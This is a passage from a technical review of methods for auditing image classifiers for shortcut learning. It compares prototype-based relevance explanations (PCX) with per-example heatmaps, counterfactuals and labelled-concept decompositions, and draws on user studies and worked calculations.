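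*Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification* (2025) takes a related approach to tissue samples, but also removes suspicious concepts. It builds a classifier on concepts from a sparse autoencoder instead of clustering relevances, and illustrates each concept with typical pieces of tissue. A person marks the concepts that look spurious, and the researchers disable these and retrain the classifier.

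After retraining, the disabled concepts no longer affected the predictions, but this was inevitable because the classifier could no longer use them. It therefore doesn't confirm that they were shortcuts. Other concepts may also carry the same information. A more informative check would compare the old and new classifiers on slides where the artifact appears equally often with and without cancer. If the artifact was a shortcut and the repair worked, the new classifier should make fewer mistakes on those slides. This test would also catch shortcuts that involve several concepts at once, which are easy to miss by eye. SpRAy also struggles to separate these, as Delzer and Bender found with their planted shortcuts.

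## Prototype audits compared with per-example explanation

An auditor might have found many of the faults in ImageNet without clustering, by reading the explanations for a class's images one at a time. Researchers first noticed the copyright tag in the horse photographs this way. Prototypes therefore need to offer some advantage over individual heatmaps.

### What prototypes add

A single explanation gives the reader no standard of comparison. Dreyer and colleagues show a flamingo that the network recognised mainly from the concepts "feather", "red colour" and "water". A reader can't tell from this explanation whether the network usually recognises flamingos this way, even though the concepts look reasonable. Comparing it with the nearest prototype shows that water is more relevant than usual and red is less relevant, while feathers are about normal. A list of the most relevant concepts would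 not reveal that red is less relevant than usual, because it contains only what the network used for this image.

Prototypes also make the search depend less on which images a person opens. Someone browsing a class may pick photographs that look odd or that the network misclassified, and so miss a shortcut that produces confident, correct answers. PCX uses every training image, but choosing images at random removes the same bias without clustering. The auditor still has to choose the layer and the number of prototypes, and to interpret the pictures. Dreyer and colleagues call their explanations "more objective", which seems fair for the search but less so for the auditor's final judgement.

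The third advantage is less work after the audit. Once someone has examined the prototypes, software can assign each new prediction to one of them and either accept the prediction or issue a warning. At 30 seconds each, reading the explanations of 10,000 predictions takes 83 hours. If the software accepts 95% of the predictions, reading the explanations of the rest takes about four hours. But the software will accept a prediction based on a common shortcut unless someone has marked its prototype as bad.

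### What single explanations add

Computing a heatmap requires only the network and one image, without choosing a number of prototypes or estimating a covariance matrix. The method therefore works equally well for a bird species with 30 photographs and for a network whose training data are unavailable.

Heatmaps also show where the evidence is in the image. PCX loses this information when it sums each channel over the image. In the "carton" class, a heatmap for the channel that detects thin lines would often show whether the channel is responding to the watermark or to the writing on the box.

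Per-example explanations are also better suited to disputes about one decision. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), experts judged explanations of credit decisions against the requirements of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. They found a global explanation, which described the model's general behaviour, unsuitable for exercising individual rights, partly because it did not refer to the customer's own case. This objection applies less to PCX because its difference vector describes an individual prediction. But if a patient asks whether a band-aid in the photograph changed the diagnosis, it doesn't help to learn that the network treated 300 other patients in much the same way.

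### How many heatmaps to read

If a share $f$ of a class relies on a shortcut and the auditor reads $n$ randomly chosen heatmaps, the chance of seeing at least one such case is

$$1 - (1-f)^n.$$

If a shortcut appears in 2% of the class, the chance of seeing it at least once in 50 heatmaps is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or 64%. A single odd heatmap is easy to dismiss and may not be enough, so the table also gives the chance of seeing at least three.

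| Share of the class with the shortcut | Expected cases in 50 heatmaps | At least one | At least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 39% | 1% |
| 2% | 1 | 64% | 8% |
| 5% | 2.5 | 92% | 46% |
| 10% | 5 | 99% | 89% |

If the shortcut appears in 2% of examples, the auditor needs 149 heatmaps for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. These figures assume that the auditor recognises every case. If the auditor recognises only half of them, the chance of finding the shortcut in 50 heatmaps falls from 64% to 39%.

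Dreyer and colleagues show six images for each prototype, so auditing eight prototypes means looking at 48 images, almost as many as in 50 separate heatmaps. Grouping the images still makes less work for the reader, who has to work out what the similar images in each of eight groups have in common instead of interpreting 50 unrelated explanations.

A shortcut that affects 2% of a class of 1,300 images appears in only 26 of them, and a group that small may get no prototype of its own. Suppose the 26 images end up in a component of 162, and the shortcut concept has 40% of the relevance in the 26 and none in the other 136. Its share of the prototype is then about 6%, and the six images nearest the centre will probably include none of the 26. Studying that prototype for longer won't help. An auditor who reads random heatmaps can calculate the chance of having missed a 2% shortcut and keep reading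 until it is acceptably small, but there is no comparable formula for the chance that clustering has hidden one.

Detecting a very common shortcut depends mainly on whether the reader notices it, because even a small random sample will almost always include it. If half the class has the shortcut, five random heatmaps will include at least one case 97% of the time.

### Whether people notice shortcuts

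Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this on 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some classifiers relied on a planted shortcut, and the researchers warned only one group about possible shortcuts.

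Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation or none. SmoothGrad produces heatmaps, TCAV measures how strongly the output depends on concepts that someone named in advance, and the third method lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
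|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, people who saw explanations were more hesitant about the faulty model than people who saw none, but they didn't reject it. With a warning, only the TCAV group rejected it. However, TCAV can't discover an unknown shortcut, because someone must first add the shortcut to its list of concepts.

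Adebayo and colleagues also compared heatmaps by computer. When the images did not contain the planted hospital tag, heatmaps from the faulty model gave no clear sign of the fault. This is the sampling problem again, since a reader who happens to open only images without the tag is unlikely to find the fault. On images with the tag, heatmaps also raised false alarms by highlighting it even for normal models that did not use it.

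*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responded with a different way to score explanations when the shortcut is unknown, and argued that some methods may be effective after all. Adebayo and colleagues tested three methods, none of which groups predictions. Their result is a reason to doubt that people will spot a shortcut unprompted, and prototypes are unlikely to remove that difficulty completely.

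People do much better when they know what to look for. Achtibat and colleagues trained one network to rely on a thick black border around the image and another to ignore it. They showed explanations of images with the border to five groups of 25 people recruited online, and asked whether the border had affected the prediction.

| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it didn't |
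|---|---|---|
| CRP heatmaps with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

CRP was significantly more accurate than all four other methods, including SHAP and ordinary LRP heatmaps. This is the most relevant user study for PCX because PCX displays its concepts with the same heatmaps and example images. The study supports that way of displaying concepts, but not the clustering.

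The false alarms would matter more in a real audit. If only one in ten suspected artifacts affected the network, then at the rates in the table, a "yes" from a CRP reader would be right only about 27% of the time. The readers' confidence would not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Participants with Integrated Gradients were the most confident, at about 77%, although their accuracy was close to chance. Those with CRP were about equally confident but rated their explanations the least clear, possibly because there was so much to look at.

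### Whether people can predict the network

Another way to test understanding is to ask people what the network will do next. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, did this with 1,150 online participants. People studied images together with the network's decisions and heatmaps, then predicted its decisions on new images without heatmaps. These are the accuracies in the last of three sessions, with Grad-CAM as the example:

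| Task | No explanation | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves, where the network used the background | 62.9% | 84.1% |
| Leaves that are hard for non-experts to tell apart | 78.6% | 82.4% |
| ImageNet images, half of them misclassified | 58.8% | 54.1% |

Heatmaps helped a lot on the husky and wolf images, where the network had learned a shortcut. Once people see that the heatmap highlights the snow, they know nearly everything they need. On ImageNet, none of the six heatmap methods helped overall. Colin and colleagues also found that standard faithfulness tests did not predict which methods helped people. The deletion scores in the PCX benchmark therefore can't replace a user study.

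As a control, some participants saw a map unrelated to the network. They did slightly worse on huskies and wolves but slightly better on leaves, so *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) overgeneralizes when it concludes from this experiment that a wrong explanation is worse than none.

With photographs, people can also rely on what they already know about the objects. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by using artificial curves. A simulated classifier sorted the curves by whether a certain short stretch contained a peak or a valley, and a heatmap marked the stretch. For three of four groups, the researchers shifted the heatmap so that only part of it was in the right place. The 200 participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the classifier's decisions for 20 more.

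| Overlap with the right stretch | Mean accuracy (guessing gives 50%) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

The difference between the first and last groups is large, at 0.87 standard deviations. But even with perfect heatmaps, many people performed close to chance, and only 14 of 51 could describe the rule. The heatmaps showed people where to look without showing which feature mattered there. Example images of a concept might help people identify that feature, but this experiment did not include any.

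### How people use prototypes and summaries

*Incremental XAI* (2024) comes closest to comparing the two kinds of audit, although it uses tables of house data instead of images. Its participants tried to predict the prices that a model would give. One group saw a single formula for all houses, another saw separate formulas for houses below and above 2,500 square feet, and a third saw a new formula for each house. (A fourth group saw one formula with adjustments for large houses.)

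The formulas for individual houses were the most accurate. They differed from the model's predictions by about $32,000 on average, compared with about $49,000 for the two subgroup formulas and about $68,000 for the single formula. But when participants predicted prices for large houses without seeing an explanation, those who had studied the subgroup formulas did better than those who had studied one formula per house. The two groups did about equally well over all houses. This supports describing a model by subgroup, especially for unusual cases. However, a PCX prototype is much harder to learn from than a formula with four features, and it has no simple boundary like 2,500 square feet.

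Eini Porat, Gutman and colleagues (2026), in *INSIGHTS*, tested ways of choosing examples to summarise a model that makes predictions from time series. Existing methods such as ProtoDash pick prototypes that represent the data. Their new method looks for important and varied events, such as sudden changes. In a user study with stock prices, people who saw its summaries understood the model's overall behaviour better than people who saw summaries from the leading alternative. This suggests that typical examples alone may not be the best summary of a model.

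*Explaining Black-Box Clustering Pipelines With Cluster-Explorer* (2024) found that people rated cluster centres 1.7 on average as summaries, compared with 5.92 for the best set of rules. The study collected only 36 evaluations, on tabular data. A PCX prototype is also a cluster centre, and people would probably rate a bare list of 512 relevances just as poorly, so the example images are essential.

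More research covers networks that learn prototypes of image parts, such as a beak or a wheel. A user study in *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022) indicated that people did not find many of these prototypes useful. In *ProDG* (2026), participants could tell better than chance which of two part-based explanations belonged to an ImageNet picture. Neither result applies directly to PCX, where a prototype represents a whole strategy.

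*Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026) argues that people naturally judge a new case by its similarity to a typical one, so it is better to give them a real prototype than to let them imagine one. Judging by similarity can lead an auditor to mistake a typical prediction for a correct one.

### A trial that would settle it

Nobody appears to have tested PCX with users, or compared prototypes with single explanations while giving both groups of readers the same amount of time. In the papers on PCX, the researchers themselves interpret the prototypes.

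A good trial would use networks with planted shortcuts, so that the right answers are known. The shortcuts should occur in 2%, 10% and 50% of a class, and some networks should have none, to measure false alarms. Each participant would get half an hour with a network and one of four kinds of material:

- CRP explanations of randomly chosen images
- PCX prototypes with their concepts
- prototypes for choosing images, plus CRP explanations of those images
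- the training images in the same groups as the prototypes, but without relevances

The last group is a control. If its members find as many shortcuts as the PCX group, the benefit comes from sorting the photographs rather than from explaining the network.

Participants should describe any problem in their own words, without a hint about what it might be. This is stricter than usual practice. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), for example, people mark suspicious concepts after being told that the models use shortcuts. That makes sense for repairing a model, but it would spoil a test of whether people can discover a problem on their own.

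The trial would also have to be larger than most in this field. It would need about 90 people per group, each examining one network, to detect a rise in the success rate from 50% to 70% with 80% power. Based on the sampling arithmetic, prototypes would probably help most when the shortcut's frequency is around 10%, which is common enough to form a cluster but rare enough that someone reading random heatmaps would see only a few cases. At 2%, PCX might well do worse than random heatmaps.

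### Counterfactual images

Delzer and Bender describe counterfactual explainers, which, like heatmaps, explain a single prediction. They look for the smallest change to an image that would change the network's decision. If the network calls a picture "waterbird" and the edit that changes its decision removes the lake but keeps the duck, the network was probably using the lake as a shortcut.

A counterfactual can give a different answer from relevance. Suppose the score for "waterbird" is

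$$s = 3 \times \text{water} + \text{beak} - 2,$$

and the decision changes when $s$ drops to zero. An image with 0.2 for water and 2 for beak has a score of 0.6. Water contributes 0.6 and beak contributes 2, so the beak has much more relevance. But the smallest change that brings the score to zero lowers water by 0.18 and beak by only 0.06. The edited image loses nearly all its water and keeps nearly all its beak. Relevance measures how much each feature contributed, while the counterfactual measures which features could most easily have changed the result. For a disputed decision, the second is often closer to what the person wants to know.

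There are usually many ways to change a classifier's decision, and a counterfactual image shows only one. The software that edits the image also has to keep it realistic. If it learned from photographs in which ducks and lakes nearly always occur together, it may change both at once, and the reader still won't know which one mattered.

The best evidence for counterfactuals comes from repairing networks. Delzer and Bender found that adding counterfactual images to the training data improved generalisation more consistently than the other correction methods they tested. This method also did not need labels showing which images contain the shortcut, which SpRAy often failed to provide. However, Colin and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with artificial images in which neither counterfactual nor concept-based explanations helped participants identify the features a model used.

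### Using both levels

The two approaches fit together well, because prototypes can help an auditor choose which images to read and single explanations are better for reading them. For one class, the procedure could be:

1. Fit the prototypes, look at the example images, and write down what each strategy seems to be.
2. Choose images to read: a few from each suspicious prototype, some with very low likelihoods, and some at random.
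3. Read a concept heatmap for each image and, where the software allows it, a counterfactual.
4. Test any suspected shortcut on more images.
5. Mark the bad prototypes, so that software can warn about new predictions that match them.

The random images in step 2 matter because the outlier score may miss the shortcut. Take again the class of 1,300 images with 26 shortcut cases, and suppose the auditor examines 20 images from the tenth with the lowest likelihoods and 30 drawn at random from the whole class. If all 26 cases are in the lowest tenth, the chance of seeing at least one is about 99%. If the likelihood is unrelated to the shortcut, the chance is 64%, the same as for 50 random images. The chance is worse than for 50 random images only if the shortcut images look more typical than average, and it falls to about 45% if none of them are in the lowest tenth.

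The images with the lowest likelihoods may all have the same problem. In the "carton" class, for instance, the auditor might look at 20 pictures of cats. Under a simple rule from Eini Porat and colleagues, the auditor would instead always choose the candidate whose nearest already chosen example is farthest away. After one or two cats, the auditor would move on to something else.

Step 4 can start with a simple statistical check before anyone edits images. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, uses examples in which the suspected cue is present but the correct label is a different class. If the classifier relies on the cue, it should wrongly predict the associated class more often in these examples than in others. An auditor could run the same check on the watermark. Suppose a network predicts "carton" for 12 of 200 watermarked photographs of other things (6%) and for 20 of 2,000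 without a watermark (1%). A difference that large is very unlikely to be chance ($z = 5.6$), so the auditor would have good reason to test the watermark in an experiment.

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people who were using explanations of credit decisions. When an explanation lacked the information they wanted, the participants often made up a plausible answer without noticing, and access to further explanations did not reliably correct this. In a second study with 316 participants, people got better at recognising unsupported conclusions when a chatbot pointed out what the explanation could not show and then offered one that could. An auditing tool could similarly include a note next to each heatmap that it describes one image, and next to each prototype that rare strategies may be missing.

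*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) summarises single explanations without fitting a mixture model. It adds up the relevance on named parts of each image, such as "person", "rock" and "sea", and compares the totals. In a human-activity classifier that had learned to rely on the scenery, the person regions had less importance than in a less biased version. The totals are easy to read, but they can't reveal a shortcut such as blur, which is not a part of the image.

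Software may eventually do most of the reading of explanations. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) uses audio language models to find and describe sounds that recur across the explanations of individual recordings. The researchers planted five shortcuts, and the classifiers learned four of them. The software described three of these clearly and the fourth, wind noise, only vaguely as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms for classifiers without a shortcut. If this works as well for images, an auditor could have software describe all 1,300 explanations in a class, and finding the 26 shortcut cases would no longer depend on which explanations were sampled.

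## Whether the prototype's concepts are what the model relies on

An auditor who reads a prototype usually draws a conclusion such as "this network recognises cartons partly by a watermark". That conclusion can be wrong even if the clustering is perfect, because the channel behind it may also respond to other things, the channel's relevance may misstate its effect on the score, or the auditor may have misnamed it.

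### Channels with several meanings

In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, channel 1660 of the penultimate layer responds strongly to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, detected this by comparing the two classes in the layer below. For each class, they averaged the relevance of every lower channel for channel 1660. The two averages had a cosine similarity of 0.47, so clocks and cauliflowers activate the channel through fairly different combinations of lower channels.

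They then split the channel into one for each class, cutting from each the connections that mattered mainly for the other class, and added a third channel to keep the network's output unchanged. Across all the channels they split, the two class channels responded about as strongly as the original to their own class (114% and 125%), and only weakly, with the opposite sign, to the other class.

A channel with two meanings does little harm in PCX as long as only one of them occurs in the class. Prototypes for "digital clock" come from pictures of clocks, so the example images for channel 1660 would show clocks too. The channel becomes a problem when both meanings occur in one class, as they may for the "carton" channel that responds to thin lines. Suppose this channel has 60% of the relevance in every carton image, because of a watermark in half of them and writing on the box in the other half.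 If the remaining relevance is distributed the same way in every image, all the vectors are identical, and no clustering algorithm can separate the shortcut from the valid strategy. If the vectors had a separate entry for each meaning, the two halves would be at (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6) in those entries, 0.85 apart.

*PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) obtains such entries by applying the idea behind PCX one layer further down. It takes the 100 images that activate a neuron most and computes how much each neuron in the layer below contributed to that activation. K-means divides the resulting vectors into two groups, and the centre of each group becomes a virtual neuron. For one neuron, the two groups were lipsticks and boars. The method assigns a new image to the virtual neuron with the nearest centre.

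Clustering the activations of the neuron's own layer gave less coherent groups than clustering relevances, as measured with CLIP, a model that places similar pictures close together. One neuron responds to vegetation on the horizon. Its layer's activations also vary with irrelevant objects in the picture, such as aeroplanes or boats, while the relevances are mostly unaffected by them. This result is useful support for clustering relevances because, unlike the PCX benchmark, it doesn't use animal classes as stand-ins for strategies.

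### Concepts spread over several channels

The reverse problem is redundancy, where several channels respond to the same thing. Pahde and colleagues ranked medical images by how likely they were to contain a known artifact, using either the best single channel or a direction that combines all channels. The combined direction generally ranked them better, which suggests that networks often represent an artifact across several channels.

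A concept looks less important than it is when several channels encode it. If a watermark has 32% of the relevance in one channel, that channel will probably top the list of concepts, but if the 32% is spread evenly over 16 channels, each has 2% and they might all miss the list. The spread also weakens the watermark's effect on the clustering. Spreading a difference evenly over $m$ channels divides its Euclidean length by $\sqrt{m}$, so the watermark would separate images by 0.08 instead of 0.32.

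### Other ways to define a concept

PCX also allows concepts that combine several channels. Each is a direction given by a column of the matrix $\mathbf{U}$ in $\mathbf{a} = \mathbf{U}\boldsymbol{\nu}$, and there are several methods for finding such directions.

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction that separates images with a labelled concept from images without it. Relevances for CAVs would be easy to read, since every entry has a name. But like TCAV, they cover only concepts that somebody has named in advance. The auditor would at least need an extra entry for the relevance that the named directions don't account for.

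Matrix factorisation needs no labels and approximates the activations as mixtures of a small number of directions. With 20 directions, a full covariance matrix has 210 distinct entries instead of the 131,328 for 512 channels, so 1,300 images would be plenty to estimate it. However, the approximation loses some of the layer's information, and Pahde and colleagues warn that there may be no direction for the artifact the auditor is looking for.

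Sparse autoencoders, by contrast, use more directions than there are channels. The one in *SCALE* (2026), a study of cancer tissue, expands 1,536 features to 12,288. A full covariance matrix for that many concepts has 75.5 million distinct entries, so an auditor would have to use k-means or diagonal covariance matrices, or keep only the few directions that matter for the class.

For some bases, the change affects the outlier score less than one might expect. Suppose there are as many directions as channels, and the layer feeds the class score through a single set of weights $\mathbf{w}$, as in the last block of a ResNet-18. If $\mathbf{r}$ is the vector of channel relevances before normalisation, the relevances in the new basis are

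$$\mathbf{r}' = \mathrm{diag}(\mathbf{U}^\top\mathbf{w})\;\mathbf{U}^{-1}\,\mathrm{diag}(\mathbf{w})^{-1}\,\mathbf{r}.$$

For a given class, this is a fixed linear transformation, and it is invertible unless some channel or direction has zero weight. When it is invertible, it leaves Mahalanobis distances unchanged, as rescaling the channels does. A single Gaussian would therefore flag the same predictions in either basis, apart from the effects of normalisation and the regulariser. The new basis would still change the k-means groups and how easy the prototypes are to read.

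*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) compares many bases on DINOv2, a vision transformer. The table shows some of the results as percentages. Coherence measures how similar the 100 images that most activate a unit are to each other. Agreement measures how similar the directions are between runs of the method on the same data.

| Basis | Coherence | Variance reproduced | Accuracy with the reconstruction | Agreement between runs |
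|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 36.2 | 100 | 84.3 | – |
| PCA | 33.0 | 84.2 | 81.8 | 100 |
| Semi-NMF (a matrix factorisation) | 51.2 | 57.2 | 78.3 | 77.3 |
| Plain sparse autoencoder | 19.3 | 47.8 | 77.6 | 13.3 |
| Archetypal sparse autoencoder | 51.6 | 84.8 | 81.3 | 86.9 |
| Matching pursuit autoencoder | 56.9 | 90.3 | 82.9 | 78.1 |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 100 | 84.3 | 91.7 |

A plain sparse autoencoder would be a poor basis for an audit, because training it twice gives mostly different concepts, and the prototypes would change with them. The newer autoencoders are much better, but they still lose 10 to 15% of the variance, and a shortcut could be in the part they lose.

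DUNE avoids this loss. Like PURE, it clusters the contributions from the layer below, but it then divides the neuron's incoming weights among several subunits whose activations add up exactly to the original neuron's activation. This would suit PCX well. The class score has the same gradient with respect to each subunit as to their sum, so the subunits' relevances add up to the original neuron's relevance. So far DUNE covers only linear layers and 1 by 1 convolutions, which excludes the 3 by 3 convolutions in the last layers of VGG-16 and ResNet-18, two of the three networks in the PCX paper.

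No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have clustered relevances in the basis of a sparse autoencoder. *SCALE* computes prototypes in such a basis, but from activations, not relevances. Each prototype is the average of the full activation codes of the tissue tiles that activate one concept most, and it represents that concept rather than a strategy.

It is also unclear how well such concepts match human ones. The training objective doesn't guarantee a match, as *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification* points out, although many units are interpretable. According to *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), most evaluations in vision still use example images and structural measures instead of checking the features against labelled concepts. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via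 Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats each feature as a hypothesis to test by intervening in the network, which would be sensible for channels too.

### When relevance equals the effect of deletion

A simple check on a concept's relevance is to delete the concept and measure how far the score falls. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, work out when this drop matches the relevance. If the class score is a linear function of the concepts plus a constant, deleting a concept, inserting it on its own and multiplying it by its gradient all give the same contribution.

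In other cases, the contributions may not add up to the score. Let $f$ be the original score, $f_A$ the score after the layer has been replaced by its reconstruction from the concepts, and $f_\varphi$ the sum of the contributions plus a baseline. With errors averaged over images as a root mean square,

$$\mathrm{error}(f, f_\varphi) \;\le\; \mathrm{error}(f, f_A) + \mathrm{error}(f_A, f_\varphi).$$

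The first term on the right is the error caused by an imperfect basis. It is at most the reconstruction error times the maximum rate at which the output of the network's upper part can change with its input. With one concept per channel, this term is zero because the reconstruction is exact. The second term is zero if the upper part is linear.

Both terms are zero for the last block of a ResNet-18, so the relevance of a channel there is exactly how much the score would drop without it. A VGG-16 has three fully connected layers after its last convolution, so the second term matters. For example, if a score is $\max(0,\, a_1 + a_2 - 3)$ and both activations are 2, the score is 1 and each relevance is 2, but deleting either channel lowers the score by only 1. Kůr and colleagues also bound the second term for curved functions, but only if the gradient changes smoothly. In a ReLU network, the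 gradient instead jumps whenever a neuron switches on or off.

### Noise, insensitivity and manipulation

These jumps also cause the noise that critics object to in gradient methods and LRP's epsilon rule. A tiny change to a picture can switch many neurons in a deep network on or off, so the gradient may change a lot while the score hardly changes.

Prototypes are less affected by this noise than single explanations. If the noise is independent between images, averaging over 160 of them reduces it by a factor of about 13. The outlier score is still noisy, because it compares a single image's vector with the prototype. Choosing a late layer reduces the noise in both, because only neurons above the chosen layer can add it. The last block of a ResNet-18 has no such neurons above it, and the gradient there is constant for each class.

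LRP's $z^+$ rule reduces the noise, but critics object that its results may hardly depend on the later layers. The rule passes on only positive shares of relevance, so relevance from different starting points tends to become more alike with each layer. Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each passes 60% of its relevance to the neuron directly below and 40% to the other one. Relevance that starts as (1, 0) for one class becomes (0.6, 0.4), then (0.52, 0.48), then (0.504, 0.496). Relevance that starts as (0, 1) for another class ends up at (0.496, 0.504), so after three layers the two classes have almost the same explanation.

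This objection mostly doesn't apply to PCX because it uses the plain epsilon rule. The mixing may also partly explain why the composite rule had lower coverage in the benchmark.

A common test for insensitivity is to randomize the weights of the later layers and check whether the explanation changes. With LRP, a heatmap of the whole image should still look somewhat similar, because relevance is proportional to activation and the same features are active in the image before and after. But if the ranking of concepts also stays the same, the vector can't be describing how the network reaches the class.

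The objection that a developer could manipulate the explanation is harder to answer. Suppose channel 1 responds to a watermark, channel 2 to the outline of the object, and channel 3 to any edge, so that $a_3 = a_1 + a_2$ on every image. A network whose score is $a_1$ relies entirely on the watermark. A developer could rewrite the score as $a_3 - a_2$ without changing any prediction. For an image with activations (2, 1, 3), the relevances would change from (2, 0, 0) to (0, −1, 3), and the watermark channel would disappear from the explanation.

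Training could also produce the second version by accident, since both fit the data equally well. The relevances correctly identify which channels contribute to the score in each network, but they don't show that both networks depend on the watermark. Two checks would reveal this dependence. The first is to paste a watermark onto a picture, which raises the score by the same amount in both networks. The second is to compute relevances in an earlier layer, where the two scores have the same gradients if the relation between the channels holds for small changes to the image. An auditor who suspects deliberate manipulation should rely on the first check.

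### Naming a concept

A relevance score, even an accurate one, belongs to a numbered channel, and someone still has to name the concept that channel represents. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) shows how easily something correlated with a concept can be mistaken for the concept itself. The paper studies probes, linear classifiers that use a layer's activations to predict whether an image contains a given concept. A probe's weights form a CAV, and researchers commonly take high probe accuracy as a sign that the CAV represents the concept.

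For each of 148 kinds of object, they trained a probe on a ResNet-50, using 50 images with the object and 50 without. They then collected 50 images that the probe had wrongly accepted and trained a second probe to recognise those. The second probe's training data contained no examples of the object, but it detected the object in new images with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the first probe. Since guessing gives 50%, features correlated with the object were enough on their own to produce about three-quarters of the first probe's advantage over chance.

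The two probes also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the probes for "sink" and "toilet". The standard probe for "car" responded partly to roads and vegetation. The one for "building" often relied on the upper corners of the image, perhaps because sky there means the photograph was taken outdoors.

PCX doesn't train probes, so this problem doesn't affect its vectors. But someone who names a channel from a few pictures can still mistake a correlated feature for the one the channel responds to. Suppose a channel responds to roads, and 90% of the pictures that activate it also contain a car. The chance that all six example images show a car is $0.9^6$, or 53%, and the person naming the channel will then probably call it "car". With 12 examples, the chance is still 28%. CRP heatmaps help if the two features are in different parts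 of the picture, as a road and a car usually are. They can't separate features in the same place, such as the colour and texture of an animal's fur.

A better check, based on the design of the second probe, is to search for images in which a named channel has high relevance but the named object is missing. If there are many such images, the name is wrong or incomplete. Images with middling relevance are also worth checking, because the most extreme examples may not be typical.

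Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues observe that researchers rarely question a direction trained for a named concept but do scrutinise directions that come without a name. This is one point in PCX's favour, because its channels come without names, so a reader at least starts without a label to confirm.

### Auditing with labelled concepts instead

In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) propose an audit that avoids naming errors of this kind because people label the concepts in advance. Two of PCX's developers are co-authors. ICON measures how much of the variance in a layer's activations each concept explains, given the other concepts and the outcome the network predicts.

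The method first uses partial least squares, which finds the combination of activations and the combination of concepts that vary together most, removes them, and repeats. ICON then divides the variance explained by each combination among the original concepts, starting with the concept that has the largest weight. That concept receives all the variance it can explain, the next receives only the additional variance it explains, and so on. Any variance that none of the concepts explains appears as a separate share.

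Rane and colleagues tested this on 90 small networks trained on artificial images. Only 15 of the 100 concepts in their pool affected the images, but many of the others were correlated with those 15. Each audit used 30 concepts and 500 images. The error is the total variation distance from the true shares, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is complete disagreement.

| Layer | ICON | Best of seven baselines |
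|---|---|---|
| First of the last three | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Second of the last three | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 |

The best baselines were ordinary regression measures. Probes and CAVs did worse, though part of their error arises because their scores were not meant to be shares of variance. An error of 0.34 is still large, since it means about a third of the importance goes to the wrong concepts.

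The skin-cancer experiment is closer to a real audit. Rane and colleagues trained a VGG-16 on images without any microscope artifact, so it could not have learned to use one. They audited it on nine test sets in which the correlation between the artifact and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. In the last two layers, ICON always gave the artifact less than 1% of the total importance of the concepts and diagnoses. A linear probe gave it up to 12%, and this share rose with the correlation in the test set, although the network was the same each time. ICON did detect the artifact in networks that had learned it, giving it a share of up to 43% at the output.

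These percentages leave out the unexplained share, which was about 80% or more in every hidden layer of the skin-cancer networks. Most of what those layers represent is therefore either something other than the nine artifacts and nine diagnoses or something a linear method can't capture.

Rane and colleagues criticize probes and CAVs, and only some of their criticism applies to relevance prototypes. Their main objection is that a layer can contain a concept that the network doesn't use. PCX largely avoids this problem by using relevances instead of activations. ICON is arguably weaker here, since it measures variance in a layer rather than the effect on the output. It attributed a share of the variance to the microscope artifact in the early layers of the clean network too. An auditor has to trace a concept to the output to see whether the network uses it.

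Correlated concepts cause trouble for PCX at the naming stage. For example, beards and neckties occur together so often in photographs of celebrities that CAVs for the two point in nearly the same direction. If a prototype shows bearded men in ties, a reader can't tell from the pictures alone which of the two the model relies on.

Another objection is that a list of scores doesn't show what is missing from it. With one concept per channel, the vector is complete apart from bias terms, but the reader usually sees only the top few entries. Adding up their absolute values, as a share of the total, would show how much of the explanation the reader sees. If the five concepts shown cover 20% of the relevance, a confident verdict is premature. The last objection, that scores can't be compared across layers, applies fully to PCX. Channels in different layers are different concepts, so the vectors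 don't connect the concept of a ruler in one layer with the concept of a ruler in the next.

ICON needs labels for every concept, while PCX needs none. A few hundred labelled images seem to be enough, as the error in the simulations levelled off at about 250. ICON can't discover a shortcut that nobody listed, but it works with a held-out test set and doesn't need the training images or a backward pass.

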